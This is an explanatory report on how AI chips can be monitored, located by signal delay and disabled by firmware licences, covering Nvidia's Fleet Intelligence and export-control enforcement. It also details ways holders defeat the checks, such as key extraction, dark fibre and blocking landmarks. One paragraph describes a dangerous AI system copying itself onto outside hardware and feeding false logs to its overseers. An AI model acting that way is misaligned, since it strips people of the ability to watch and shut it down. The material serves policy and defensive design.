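# Remote monitoring and tamper-proof switch-off mechanisms for advanced AI hardware: feasibility and limits

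## How AI chips can be watched and switched off: the background

Remote monitoring and switch-off mechanisms for AI hardware let someone remotely observe the chips that train and run AI models, and stop those chips in an emergency, even if their holder objects. They range from ordinary measures, such as a cloud company closing a customer's account, to hypothetical ones, such as circuits inside a chip that stop working unless a regulator keeps signing permissions. Some of the parts are in daily use. For example, Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips, runs a service that checks the identity and software of its chips over the internet. Off-switches designed to resist tampering by the chip's owner are much further from use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveyed twenty mechanisms and listed these among the ones that still need research and development.

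### The chips

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly multiplying and adding large tables of numbers. The usual example is the Nvidia H100, which has 80 billion transistors. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a frontier developer using more than 100,000 H100s for training. In the data centre, fast links join neighbouring chips into groups, and network cards and switches join the groups into a cluster. Each chip does part of the job and must keep exchanging intermediate results with the others, so the links matter nearly as much as the chips.

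Anyone can copy data and algorithms and send them anywhere, but a chip is in one place at a time, and anyone without one has to get it from someone else. Ansari sums up the case for governing AI through computing power by calling it detectable (large training runs need buildings and a great deal of electricity), excludable (a seller can decline to sell) and quantifiable (one can count operations). Governance is also easier because the supply chain depends on a few firms. Nvidia designs most of these chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes them, and the Dutch firm ASML builds machines that the factories need. As of 2023, high-end AI chips were fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced, according to the share O'Gara and colleagues cite, so a rule aimed at them would affect few other chips.

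The case for controlling AI through its chips gets weaker with time. Better algorithms reach a given level of ability with less computation, and start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines scattered across continents, over ordinary internet connections. Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training it, so it can be done at more sites, which are smaller and harder to find. O'Gara and colleagues expect scattered training to weaken limits on cluster size most. Licences and location checks should be less affected because they apply to each chip separately.

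### Where one can watch or stop them

There are five layers at which someone can do this, from the power line down to the transistor, and different people control each.

At the **power supply**, a meter can be used to monitor a data centre and a breaker to switch it off. A Texas law signed in June 2025 lets the state's grid operator disconnect data centres remotely when the grid is under extreme stress, as Inside Climate News reported in *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers*. The law covers customers who draw at least 75 megawatts, and its purpose is to prevent blackouts, not to stop AI. Cutting grid power is a weak way to stop a computer because data centres can run on backup generators. Under the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, the operator may direct large customers in an emergency either to reduce their demand or to start their own backup generators,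 so a data centre can comply while its chips keep running. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) cites two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost grid power.

Electricity metering is also a crude way to detect AI training. Training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. That is an average of 150 kilowatts, or one five-hundredth of the Texas threshold. Power draw alone also does not distinguish AI training from other computing, such as a climate simulation.

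In the **building**, the data-centre operator can shut down a single server or the whole site. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, compare this to the emergency shutdown systems in refineries and chemical plants, which halt a process when instruments detect a hazard. They also warn that broader shutdowns affect more bystanders. Monitoring can run inside the server itself. NVIDIA (2026) describes a product called Sentry that runs on separate, isolated hardware, monitors AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) and contains threats within milliseconds.

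The **cloud operator**, which rents out chips, already records chip-hours, chip types and network use for billing, and it can suspend a customer's account. Ansari reports that classifiers using such records have identified AI training with 95% accuracy. But those customers were not hiding anything, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers on customers who are. An operator also sees only its own machines. A customer could split one large run into dozens of small ones at different companies, or buy chips and not use the cloud at all.

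**Firmware** is the low-level software stored on a device that controls how its hardware starts and runs. Firmware checks stop an iPhone from installing unauthorised applications, and Google remotely checks that the chips in its own data centres are uncompromised, according to *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Intel has sold processors with features that a customer unlocks by licence.

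At the **circuit** level, the control is built into the silicon. A bank card's chip, for example, holds a secret key that the cardholder can use but cannot read. For AI chips, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes thousands of small security blocks spread through the processor. Software updates could neither remove these blocks nor add them to existing chips, and new hardware takes years to design and longer to replace the old. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) acknowledges that chips made before any such feature will stay in service for a substantial period.

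### Checking a chip from a distance

Controls in firmware and circuits depend on verifying who sent a message, which digital signatures make possible. The signer has two linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature for a particular message, and anyone with the public key can check whether the signature and message match. The check fails if even one character has changed. Nobody has a practical way to work out the private key from the public one, although a large quantum computer would make this possible for the schemes in common use.

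A chip keeps its private key in its root of trust, a small part that also checks everything loaded after it. Nvidia fuses keys into each H100 at the factory, and at start-up the chip verifies the signature on its firmware. This makes remote attestation possible. The chip produces a signed statement about its identity and the software it runs, and someone elsewhere checks it. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, published by the internet's main standards body, the IETF, describes the general pattern and gives the example of a bank whose system might refuse to transact with a machine not known to be in a good state.

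Suppose a regulator wants to check one H100 in a distant data centre. A user's post on Nvidia's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, sets out the sequence, which in simplified form is this:

1. The checker generates a nonce, a number used once, and sends it to the server that contains the chip.
2. A processor inside the chip takes measurements of the firmware and driver (short digital fingerprints of the code) and signs them together with the nonce.
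3. The checker fetches the chip's certificate, a signed document that ties the public key to that chip, and confirms that it traces back to Nvidia and that nobody has revoked it.
4. With the public key from the certificate, the checker tests the signature on the report.
5. The checker compares the measurements with reference values for approved software.

Without the nonce, the chip's holder could record one good report and resend it for years. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, a matching nonce also ensures that the response to a lookup of revoked certificates is not a replay. NVIDIA already runs all this as a service. Its *nras introduction* describes the service as suitable for anything from one workstation to data centres with thousands of chips, and states that the company collects IP addresses and the chip's unique identity.

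A valid attestation report shows which chip produced it and what software the chip had loaded, but not what model the chip was training. Locating the chip requires further measurement. Attestation also cannot by itself stop anyone from using a chip. An owner can avoid sending reports by keeping the chip offline, and a regulator who finds the missing reports suspicious needs some other way to act.

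### Orders and dead man's switches

A remote switch-off command works only if it reaches the chip. A holder who wants to keep computing can block it by unplugging the network cable or filtering the traffic.

With a dead man's switch, a chip runs normally only while it has a valid usage licence, a signed permission for a set time or a set amount of computation. The authorizer, the person or body that holds the signing keys, issues the licence and can stop the chip by letting it run out. A disconnected chip can't receive a shutdown command, so unless someone visits the site or cuts the power, it can be stopped only by something already inside it, such as an expiring licence. *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains that the chip can verify a licence entirely offline, and that a renewal can be delivered physically if there is no connection. Expiry doesn't have to stop the chip completely. Ansari describes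 a scheme from the research institute RAND in which the chip falls back to 1% of its performance.

Letting a licence expire stops a chip only after a delay. Suppose licences last thirty days and the authorizer renews each one on the day it expires. If it decides at a random moment to stop a chip, the chip will run for another fifteen days on average and thirty at worst. One-day licences would cut the longest delay to a day, but then a day's breakdown at the authorizer would also halt every honest user. When an AI system is doing damage by the minute, sending a switch-off order over a working connection is much faster than waiting for a licence to expire.

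### Tampering, and who might do it

Someone who holds a chip can take it to a laboratory and spend as long as they like tampering with it. Engineers have three kinds of defence, and one device may combine them. A tamper-evident device shows traces of interference that an inspector can find, like the broken seal on a medicine bottle, so its value depends on how good the inspections are. A tamper-resistant device makes interference difficult and expensive. A tamper-responding device detects interference and erases its keys or disables itself.

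No device is tamper-proof, though the word is common in proposals as a goal. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), for instance, calls for a "tamper-proof enclosure" around the AI chip and a second processor that monitors it. Ansari quotes earlier work in which the same designers admit that first versions "may need to compromise on security". CNAS treats tamper evidence as the realistic next step, sufficient where inspectors can visit occasionally, with stronger protection to follow in later generations of chips. It estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to build adequate security.

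How much protection is enough depends on the attacker, and Ansari separates three grades:

- A company that wants to avoid fees or reporting duties will mostly attack through software. It might alter the firmware, disguise its workloads or look for mistakes in the code that checks licences. Signed firmware and a properly enforced start-up check can in principle deal with much of this.
- A well-funded non-state group can also attack the hardware, selectively and with tools on open sale. It can infer a secret key from tiny variations in the chip's power use, or jolt the voltage at the moment of the licence check so that the check misfires.
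- A state can open a chip, probe its wiring and edit the circuit with a beam of ions. It may also be able to plant a weakness at the design stage or in the factory, which would then be in every chip of the production run.

Ansari argues that even a state cannot afford to edit thousands of chips one by one. Protection would therefore be sufficient if it made cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and non-state groups, and made cheating by states detectable. This argument is persuasive where each chip has its own lock, but less persuasive for limits on cluster size. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a few compromised devices could pass results between clusters that are supposed to be separate.

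Besides an adversary's resources, it matters how open the hostility is. CNAS sorts settings into minimal, covert and open hostility. A government that has signed a treaty and cheats in secret has to worry about leaving traces. Tamper evidence is useless against a government that has smuggled in its chips and admits no inspectors, because it doesn't have to worry about the traces it leaves.

### Three purposes and five questions

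Proposals for watching and stopping chips often run together three purposes that need different things.

Enforcing export controls, such as the US limits on selling advanced chips to China, requires detecting diversion, which is the movement of an exported chip to an unauthorised place or user. The chip's holder is assumed to be working against detection from the start. How quickly diversion is detected matters little, and losing track of a few chips is tolerable.

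Speed is critical when stopping a dangerous AI system, and the holder of the chips may be eager to help. Powerful systems are hard to shut down because they run across many machines, with "no single plug to pull" (Axios, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, 2026). Colgan and colleagues describe six escalating responses, from monitoring by the developer to cutting grid power, each of which can fail in its own way. Copies may already be running on hardware that the developer does not control, or the AI system may have fed false logs to the people watching it. Protecting the switch-off mechanism from the chip's owner matters less here than sending the shutdown order through a channel that the AI system cannot reach.

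Verifying a treaty requires evidence that convinces rival governments without revealing their AI models. The treaty must also settle who holds the keys, since few states would let a rival switch off their data centres. One suggestion is to require a quorum, a minimum number of governments that must sign a licence together before it is valid. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the usual model for such arrangements, works with the consent of its member states and has no power to disable a reactor remotely.

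Five questions bring these differences out in any particular mechanism, whether it is in service, exists as a prototype or is only a design:

1. What does it sense: power draw, location, software, the amount of computation, or nothing at all?
2. Who can give the order to stop, or withhold the permission to run?
3. When communication fails, or the holder cuts it, does the chip stop or carry on?
4. What would it take to tamper with it, and how many chips would one success unlock?
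5. Whose consent does it need: the owner's, the manufacturer's, or that of the government on whose territory the chip stands?

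## Finding out where chips are: signal delay and Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

An attestation report identifies a chip without giving its location, but the time a signed reply takes to arrive limits how far away the chip can be. Delay-based location verification uses that limit to check whether an exported chip is still in the country where it should be. Brass and Aarne proposed it for AI chips in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, published in 2024 by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Nvidia has since built the idea into Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service it announced in December 2025 as an option for customers. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require many cloud companies outside the United States to use the service.

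Satellite navigation would be more precise than signal delay, but its signals are easy to fake. IAPS cites researchers who built a device for about $200 that does this. The real signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre either, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). Internet addresses are no more reliable, because a chip's holder can route its traffic through a computer in another country. Delay is harder to fake because no signal travels faster than light.

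### How a signed reply limits the distance

The server that does the timing is known as a landmark. It stands at a known place, and whoever relies on the result has to trust it. A check goes like this:

1. The landmark generates a nonce, records the time on its own clock and sends the nonce to the chip.
2. The chip signs the nonce with its private key and sends it back.
3. The landmark records the arrival time and checks the signature.
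4. It repeats the exchange and keeps the shortest round trip, since congestion can only make a trip longer. An unsigned design paper with the same title as the IAPS report, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, suggests about 20 repetitions.
5. It converts the shortest time into a maximum distance.

As in ordinary attestation, the nonce rules out replies recorded in advance. If several landmarks run the check, each result places the chip within a circle around that landmark, so the chip must be where the circles overlap.

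If T is the round-trip time and v is the speed of the signal, the distance d obeys

d ≤ v × T / 2

The round-trip time is divided by two because the signal covers the distance twice. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,000 km away. In a vacuum, light travels about 300 km per millisecond, which would put the limit at 1,500 km. The vacuum limit is looser, but it holds for any equipment because no signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum.

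For example, a landmark in Singapore might receive a reply in 8 milliseconds from a chip lawfully in Kuala Lumpur and in 40 milliseconds from one smuggled to Shenzhen. Both replies take longer than light would need to travel the distance, because cables bend and routers take time to forward messages.

| | Chip in Kuala Lumpur | Chip in Shenzhen |
|---|---|---|
| Actual distance from Singapore | about 300 km | about 2,600 km |
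| Shortest possible round trip at vacuum speed | 2 ms | 17.3 ms |
| Round trip in this example | 8 ms | 40 ms |
| Maximum distance the landmark can infer | 1,200 km | 6,000 km |

The first chip is within 1,200 km of Singapore. Hainan, the nearest large piece of Chinese territory, is about 2,000 km away, so the chip cannot be there or anywhere farther north in China. Any reply within 13 milliseconds would have established this.

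The second chip could be anywhere within 6,000 km, a range that covers practically all of China but also Kuala Lumpur. A slow reply therefore leaves open whether the chip is in China. In Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025), Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, another think tank, described the result as two groups of chips, those that smugglers have very probably not moved and those that "warrant further investigation". He thought even this would be a large improvement for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls within the US Commerce Department and had no idea which chips to investigate once they were overseas.

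Every millisecond the chip takes to sign the nonce also adds 150 km to the strict limit, so slow signing could make the test useless near a border. AI accelerators generally cannot run such a protocol by themselves. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which names no author, has the server's ordinary processor handle the messages, but warns that this processor must only relay what the accelerator signs and must never be able to sign in its place.

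### Added delay and false alarms

The holder controls the cables around the chip and can delay its replies, but this only makes the chip look farther away. If the smuggler in Shenzhen delays each reply by another 40 milliseconds, the inferred maximum distance doubles to 12,000 km. To pass, the chip would have to answer within 13 milliseconds, which is impossible because light takes 17 milliseconds to make the round trip.

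Locating chips by signal delay only works if the rule requires a chip to prove that it is near a landmark. A rule that acted only on chips that appeared to be in China would be easy to defeat, because a smuggler could add delay until the chip might be anywhere. IAPS therefore recommends a hard time limit for replies. If a reply takes longer, the authority assumes that the chip may be in a restricted location. AI Frontiers adds that a reply so slow that the chip could be anywhere on Earth would itself be a sign of tampering.

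Systems that estimate a chip's most likely position are more vulnerable than systems that only set a maximum distance from each landmark. The chip's holder can push the estimate in a chosen direction by delaying replies to some landmarks more than others. IAPS cites a 2010 experiment by Gill and colleagues in which this moved the apparent position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of escaping detection. In a system that only sets maximum distances, each distance defines a circle around a landmark. Selective delay makes some of these circles bigger, but the chip's true position stays inside all of them.

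The strict vacuum-speed limit can fail honest users, though. IAPS works through an example with a landmark in Osaka, using real network measurements. A chip in Tokyo has a one-way time of 4.665 milliseconds, which at fibre speed puts it within 933 km of Osaka, too near to be in China. A chip in Shanghai has a one-way time of 24.24 milliseconds and could be up to 4,848 km away. At the vacuum speed, the limit for the Tokyo chip grows to 1,400 km. Shanghai is only about 1,360 km from Osaka, so the test can no longer show that the Tokyo chip is outside China. After trying other real ping times, IAPS expected the vacuum-speed test to fail compliant chips often, perhaps in more than half of cases.

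Assuming that signals travel at fibre speed avoids many of these failures but may allow an attack. Radio and laser links through air or space carry signals at nearly the speed of light in a vacuum, so a chip behind such a link could appear up to a third closer than it is. With a perfect link, the Shenzhen chip would respond to the Singapore landmark in 17.3 milliseconds. At fibre speed, that would put the chip within about 1,730 km of Singapore, so it would pass the location check. IAPS thinks this attack would take a great deal of effort and might not work, because moving the signal between fibre and air adds delay.

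Some designs go further and use measurements to estimate how distance relates to delay. In the unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips*, landmarks ping each other, and the system fits a curve that covers about 95% of the results. This gives tighter estimates, but it assumes that the chip's traffic is about as slow as other traffic. A smuggler could lease dark fibre, a private strand of cable that avoids the congestion and detours of the public internet, and make the chip appear closer than it is without any special equipment. IAPS estimates that a strand from Kaliningrad in Russia to Gdansk in Poland, about 100 km away, would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month, which is not much for someone with a building full of AI chips.

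Most failed checks would probably have innocent causes. Internet routes depend more on commercial agreements between networks than on distance. IAPS found that a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is nine times as far. Repeating the measurement helps when congestion is temporary, and the unsigned design would flag a chip only after suspicious readings over hours or days. Repetition doesn't help when the route is always indirect, which requires a closer landmark. If an authority checked 100,000 chips a day and 1% of the legitimately located ones failed, it would have 1,000 chips a day to investigate, and slow replies from smuggled chips would be hard to pick out among them.

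### Why the key must stay secret

All of this assumes that the signature comes from the chip itself. A decoy computer in Kuala Lumpur that lacks the chip's key does not help the smuggler, because it has to forward each nonce to Shenzhen and wait for the signed reply, and the landmark measures the extra delay. If the smuggler has copied the key into the decoy, the decoy can sign within a few milliseconds, and the landmark will accept a chip that is 2,600 km away. More landmarks would not reveal the decoy, since all of them would correctly measure the distance to it.

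James Petrie, a specialist in computing security, told AI Frontiers that, according to Nvidia's documents, the key is on the chip itself, where it is tiny and difficult to remove. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access might still extract it, which is a general problem of tamper resistance. Each chip has its own key, so a smuggler who extracts keys by opening chips has to open every one. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes a new class of protected hardware but says that location checks do not need most of it. They need a chip that can prove its identity, and better physical protection for the key would make the result much more trustworthy.

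Tee and Happel would identify the chip by its physical quirks instead of a stored key. Small manufacturing differences make each chip behave slightly differently, which can serve as a fingerprint. Their method recognised chips it had measured before with up to 100% accuracy, though only in small-scale tests. It would also have to tell apart thousands of chips of the same model and resist a holder trying to imitate another chip's fingerprint.

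The landmarks need protecting as well. Someone who takes over a landmark can make it report any signal delay they choose, and IAPS cites work in which controlling a third of the landmarks shifted the estimated position by about 700 km. This is a reason to keep landmarks out of China, even though landmarks there would make the measurements more precise.

### From the 2024 proposal to working prototypes

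Brass and Aarne mainly concluded that chip designers could add location checks with software alone. They noted that the H100 already had a security module and could probably get the feature through a firmware update. They also distinguished the hard problem of finding a chip that could be anywhere from the easier one of confirming that it is not in a restricted country. They thought several dozen landmarks worldwide would be enough for the easier problem, with a few in each region far from China and Russia and one for each major city or subregion near them. They estimated that setup and several years of operation would cost under $1 million in total.

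Later estimates are higher. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) estimates up to $1 million for the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmarks. The landmark range corresponds to 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, figures that Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* attributes to IAPS. Even the top of that range is small beside Nvidia's revenue, so cost is a weak argument against the method.

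Delay-based checks have also worked on real H100s. According to Transformer, the demonstration used landmarks on Google Cloud Run, a commercial service for running programs on Google's servers, and the chips supplied the signatures with their existing attestation feature. This supports the claim that the method needs neither new silicon nor specially built landmarks. But Avellar and Grunewald call the prototype "rudimentary", and neither they nor Transformer give a measured accuracy for it. *The Chip Security Act*, a paper by CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that wants location checks made compulsory, also cites the H100 prototypes, but its precision figure of about 50 miles (80 km) is for the method in general.

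Published measurements exist for other Nvidia chips. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) tested whether chips rented from cloud companies were where the companies claimed. In one run, Alpay and Alpay timed messages from the rented machine to 30 public landmark servers. The tightest limit this gave was that the machine was within 3,168 km of one landmark. The test correctly rejected nine distant cities but accepted Reykjavik as well as Sofia, the claimed site.

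They then reversed the direction and had probes around the world time their own messages to the machine, with much better results. For a B200, a chip from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, 168 probes placed the machine within 44 km of the claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations. The nearest probe had a round trip of 0.79 milliseconds, which by the formula puts it at most 79 km away. They discarded a 169th probe because its location had been recorded wrongly, making its reply time physically impossible. For an older V100, whose nearest reliable probe could only limit the distance to 298 km, the result was 270 km. Accuracy depended mostly on whether there was a probe nearby.

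These runs timed a reply from the server's network port, not a signature from the AI chip. This located the server, and Alpay and Alpay linked the chip to it using a fingerprint of the chip's memory timings. The fingerprint distinguished two chips with 100% accuracy, but they were different products, and the paper relies on earlier work by others to claim that it would also distinguish chips of the same model. None of the hosts tried to cheat, and Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that a host can refuse to run the test or cut the power.

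Earlier research on locating ordinary computers gives similar figures. The unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips* cites a 2022 study that located them to within 100 km in Europe using 80 landmarks, and a 2024 study that achieved comparable precision in the United States using 450. That is precise enough to tell Malaysia from China, but borderline for telling Gdansk from Kaliningrad. The European and US results also don't establish what accuracy is achievable in and around the countries under export controls, which O'Gara and colleagues list as an open question.

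### Fleet Intelligence

At least one company was tracking its chips before Nvidia offered to. Google tracks the location of its in-house AI chips for security purposes, according to two people Reuters interviewed in 2025. But Google owns those chips and the buildings that house them, whereas Nvidia sells its chips and was publicly claiming at the time that it could not track them after the sale.

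In December 2025 Nvidia confirmed that it had built software that could indicate which country a chip was operating in. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling* reported that installing it would be optional for customers. The software uses the chips' confidential-computing features, which protect data from the machine's operator and can sign attestation reports. Nvidia planned to start with Blackwell chips, because their attestation is stronger than that of the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100. It was exploring options for older hardware, according to TechInformed.

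Nvidia presented the software as a tool for running a large data centre, and most of what it reports is unrelated to smuggling. The customer installs a program, called an agent, on its servers, and the agent sends readings to a dashboard that Nvidia hosts. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* lists power use (including short spikes), chip and memory use, the health of the links between chips, hot spots and poor airflow, and differences in software between machines. The dashboard also lists the customer's chips by site. The agent's code is open source, so a customer can inspect what it sends.

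For location, the service combines these readings with signal delay, which is harder to fake. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) warns that whoever controls the host computer can reset, forge or suppress counters on today's commercial chips, including the H100. A dishonest customer could therefore feed the dashboard false readings about workload or temperature. But because no signal travels faster than light, it could not make a distant chip seem close to a landmark unless it had the chip's key and could have a nearer machine answer instead. Avellar and Grunewald describe the landmarks as servers that Nvidia runs, so a government that uses the results has to trust Nvidia's measurements. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the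 location is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best.

Nvidia says the service cannot stop a chip. "There is no kill switch," it said in a statement quoted by Mujtaba in *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location*, adding that no feature in its chips lets Nvidia or anyone else disable them remotely. According to Tom's Hardware, if Nvidia discovered smuggled chips in China through the service, it could not switch them off, although it might be able to work out how they got there. If a customer uninstalls the agent or cuts the connection, the chips keep running, but Nvidia can no longer track them through the service.

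#### From option to requirement

An optional tracker is a poor defence against smuggling, since smugglers will not opt in. Nvidia began to tighten its terms in November 2026. Early that month, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud providers in the region had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners. On 30 November, the day before its chief executive was due to face questions in Congress, Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States will have to use Fleet Intelligence. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies whose business is renting out AI chips. The records will feed into BIS audits, and Nvidia will keep checking customers' sites after delivery, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress*. The tool is free (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To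 Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Nvidia gave no start date, according to Voltgrid News.

This duty comes from Nvidia's own terms of business. Separately, Congress has been considering, in the Chip Security Act, whether US law should impose one on all exported AI chips. Nvidia's sanctions are presumably commercial, such as refusing further sales. A neocloud that wants Nvidia's next generation of chips therefore has a strong reason to comply, but a company that has already bought all the chips it wants, or gets them from a reseller, has much less to lose.

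Nvidia said the service already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, about as many as one frontier developer may use for training. O'Gara and colleagues write of scaling location checks to "millions" of high-performance AI chips. If only two million are installed, Fleet Intelligence covers about 5% of them. It also covers fewer chips than the 140,000 that were smuggled to China in 2024 alone, according to an estimate cited by CAIS Action Fund. The covered chips are not a random sample, because until now they have belonged to operators who chose to report, and those operators are the least likely to be hiding anything.

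The new rule will bring in more operators, including some who would not have volunteered. But it applies to companies that rent out chips, and a smuggler doesn't have to pose as one. Erich Grunewald of IAPS told Transformer that smugglers usually use a shell company or distributor in a third country, such as Malaysia, to import the chips legally, relabel them and ship them on. That company may no longer exist by the time anyone asks where the chips are.

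### Chips that never connect

A chip has to be installed, powered and online before it can respond to a landmark. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the method therefore reveals little about where chips are between export and installation, when they are in crates and warehouses. A shell company would also send them on during this period. If the chips later come online in China and contact a landmark, the signal delay may reveal their location, but a smuggler who knows this will prevent that contact.

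Doing so hardly hinders the smuggler, because training a model needs no connection outside the cluster. The smuggler can also keep the site online and use a firewall to block only the landmarks. The unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips* notes that ordinary firewalls already block the kind of incoming message that landmarks send, so honest owners would have to change their settings to take part.

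The authority then has to work out why a chip has not responded. It can only notice the missing response if someone keeps a register of which chips exist, who owns them and where they should be. Even then, there may be a legitimate reason. The chip may be a spare, broken, or in an air-gapped data centre, which its owner has cut off from outside networks for security. O'Gara and colleagues list compatibility with such sites among the problems still to solve.

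Someone has to check in person on chips that send no signal. Inspectors can visit, but they need to test that the machines work, not just read the labels. US prosecutors allege that one group of smugglers showed inspectors non-working replica servers labelled with the right serial numbers. Avellar and Grunewald describe another option, in which BIS picks serial numbers at random and gives the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. The short deadline makes it difficult to bring a chip back from China in time.

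A small number of random requests can catch large-scale diversion. If an owner has diverted one chip in ten, 20 random requests have an 88% chance of hitting at least one missing chip (1 − 0.9²⁰). If it has diverted one in a hundred, the chance falls to 18%. The burden on honest owners would be modest, since data centres routinely replace failed chips. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at a US supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year. But the scheme needs storage space and trained staff at embassies, as well as the register, which nobody has built yet.

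### Remote users of lawfully placed chips

Even a location check that works perfectly can fail to reveal who is using the chip. Cloud customers send programs and data and receive results over the internet, so a Chinese developer can train a model on chips in Indonesia or Malaysia without moving any hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* lists this and smuggling as the two ways Chinese companies get to use restricted chips.

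The newsletter Roko's Basilisk reports that Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecoms operator, bought 32 server racks containing 2,304 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and that a Chinese AI start-up gained access to them through a legal cloud arrangement. If Indosat had been running Fleet Intelligence, it would have shown every chip in the right country. The unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips* excludes such cases from the scope of its design, and more accurate location checks would not detect them.

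The US government has begun to treat remote access as a separate problem. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced a rule on it, arguing that data centres in third countries could otherwise be used to get around US export restrictions (IANS, *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*, 2026). The rule concerns Malaysia and Singapore, according to Martin, but Nvidia said it would apply it worldwide.

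Enforcing such a rule requires knowing who the customers are, which signal delay can't reveal. The cloud company has to check identities and ownership, and somebody has to check the cloud company. Avellar and Grunewald suggest auditing how much computing capacity providers sell to each customer. They rate this as only moderately effective, and nobody yet does it for export controls. The shell companies that buy chips for smugglers can also rent them. A cloud provider in Kuala Lumpur may know exactly where its chips are and have a signed contract with a local firm, but not know who controls the firm.

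## Usage licences enforced by firmware

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence can show that a chip is in the wrong country, but it cannot disable the chip. Offline licensing, a form of dead man's switch, could disable it, because the chip works only while it holds an unused licence from a regulator. CNAS and RAND both proposed the idea in January 2024. A few months later, Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, set out the simplest version he could devise, which a manufacturer might be able to deliver by firmware update to chips already sold. All of these are still only designs, and the closest commercial product is Intel On Demand, which unlocks extra features on server processors.

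### From request to expiry

Petrie's chip needs to hold four things:

- a device ID, unique to the chip and very hard to change
- the regulator's public key, which sits inside the firmware, so that nobody can swap it without breaking the manufacturer's signature on the firmware
- the number of the last licence it used, in memory that the owner cannot rewrite
- a meter showing how many clock cycles the chip may still run.

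A clock cycle is one tick of the chip's internal clock. Petrie chose to meter cycles because every AI chip can already count them and they closely track running time. Cycle counts don't show what the chip is computing, but he only wanted to turn chips on or off.

The licence is a small signed file with a device ID, a licence number and an allowance of cycles. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, roughly the speed of an H100, that lasts 6.8 days. The process runs as follows:

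1. The owner collects the device IDs of its chips and sends them to the regulator, perhaps with the chips' location and purpose. For a data centre with no outside connection, an email from another computer is enough.
2. If the regulator approves, it signs a licence for each chip with its private key. The manufacturer may distribute the licences, but Petrie would not let it decide who gets them, since it might approve a customer just to avoid bad publicity.
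3. When the chip starts, it first verifies its firmware and then looks for a licence. It checks that the device ID is its own, that the licence number is higher than any it has used, that the allowance is reasonable (not negative, for instance) and that the signature matches the regulator's key.
4. If the licence passes, the chip records the number, adds the allowance to its meter and runs normally.
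5. The meter counts down. At zero the chip halts and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it reports an error and refuses to compute anything until it gets one.

The signature check stops owners from forging licences, the device ID stops them from using one licence on other chips, and the licence number stops them from using it twice on the same chip. This last defence is the hardest to build. If the chip keeps its record of used licence numbers in ordinary flash memory, the owner can copy the memory, use up a licence and then restore the copy, and the chip will accept the same licence again.

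Petrie proposes recording licences in eFuses, tiny fuses that a chip can blow but never repair. Chips already use them to store their minimum firmware version. But he guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits. If each weekly licence takes one bit, 100 bits would last less than two years. Restarts would use up the bits faster, because a chip in this design loses its remaining allowance when it powers down and needs a new licence when it restarts.

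A chip without suitable memory could instead generate a fresh request, including a nonce, each time it starts. The regulator signs the request and the owner returns it to the chip. The chip then needs no record of past licences to prevent their reuse, but every restart depends on the regulator.

Petrie's licence also has no expiry date. It runs out only when the chip has used its licensed cycles, so an owner can stockpile licences and keep computing after the regulator stops issuing them. He suggests that before signing more licences, regulators demand an attestation report showing that the chip has used its old ones.

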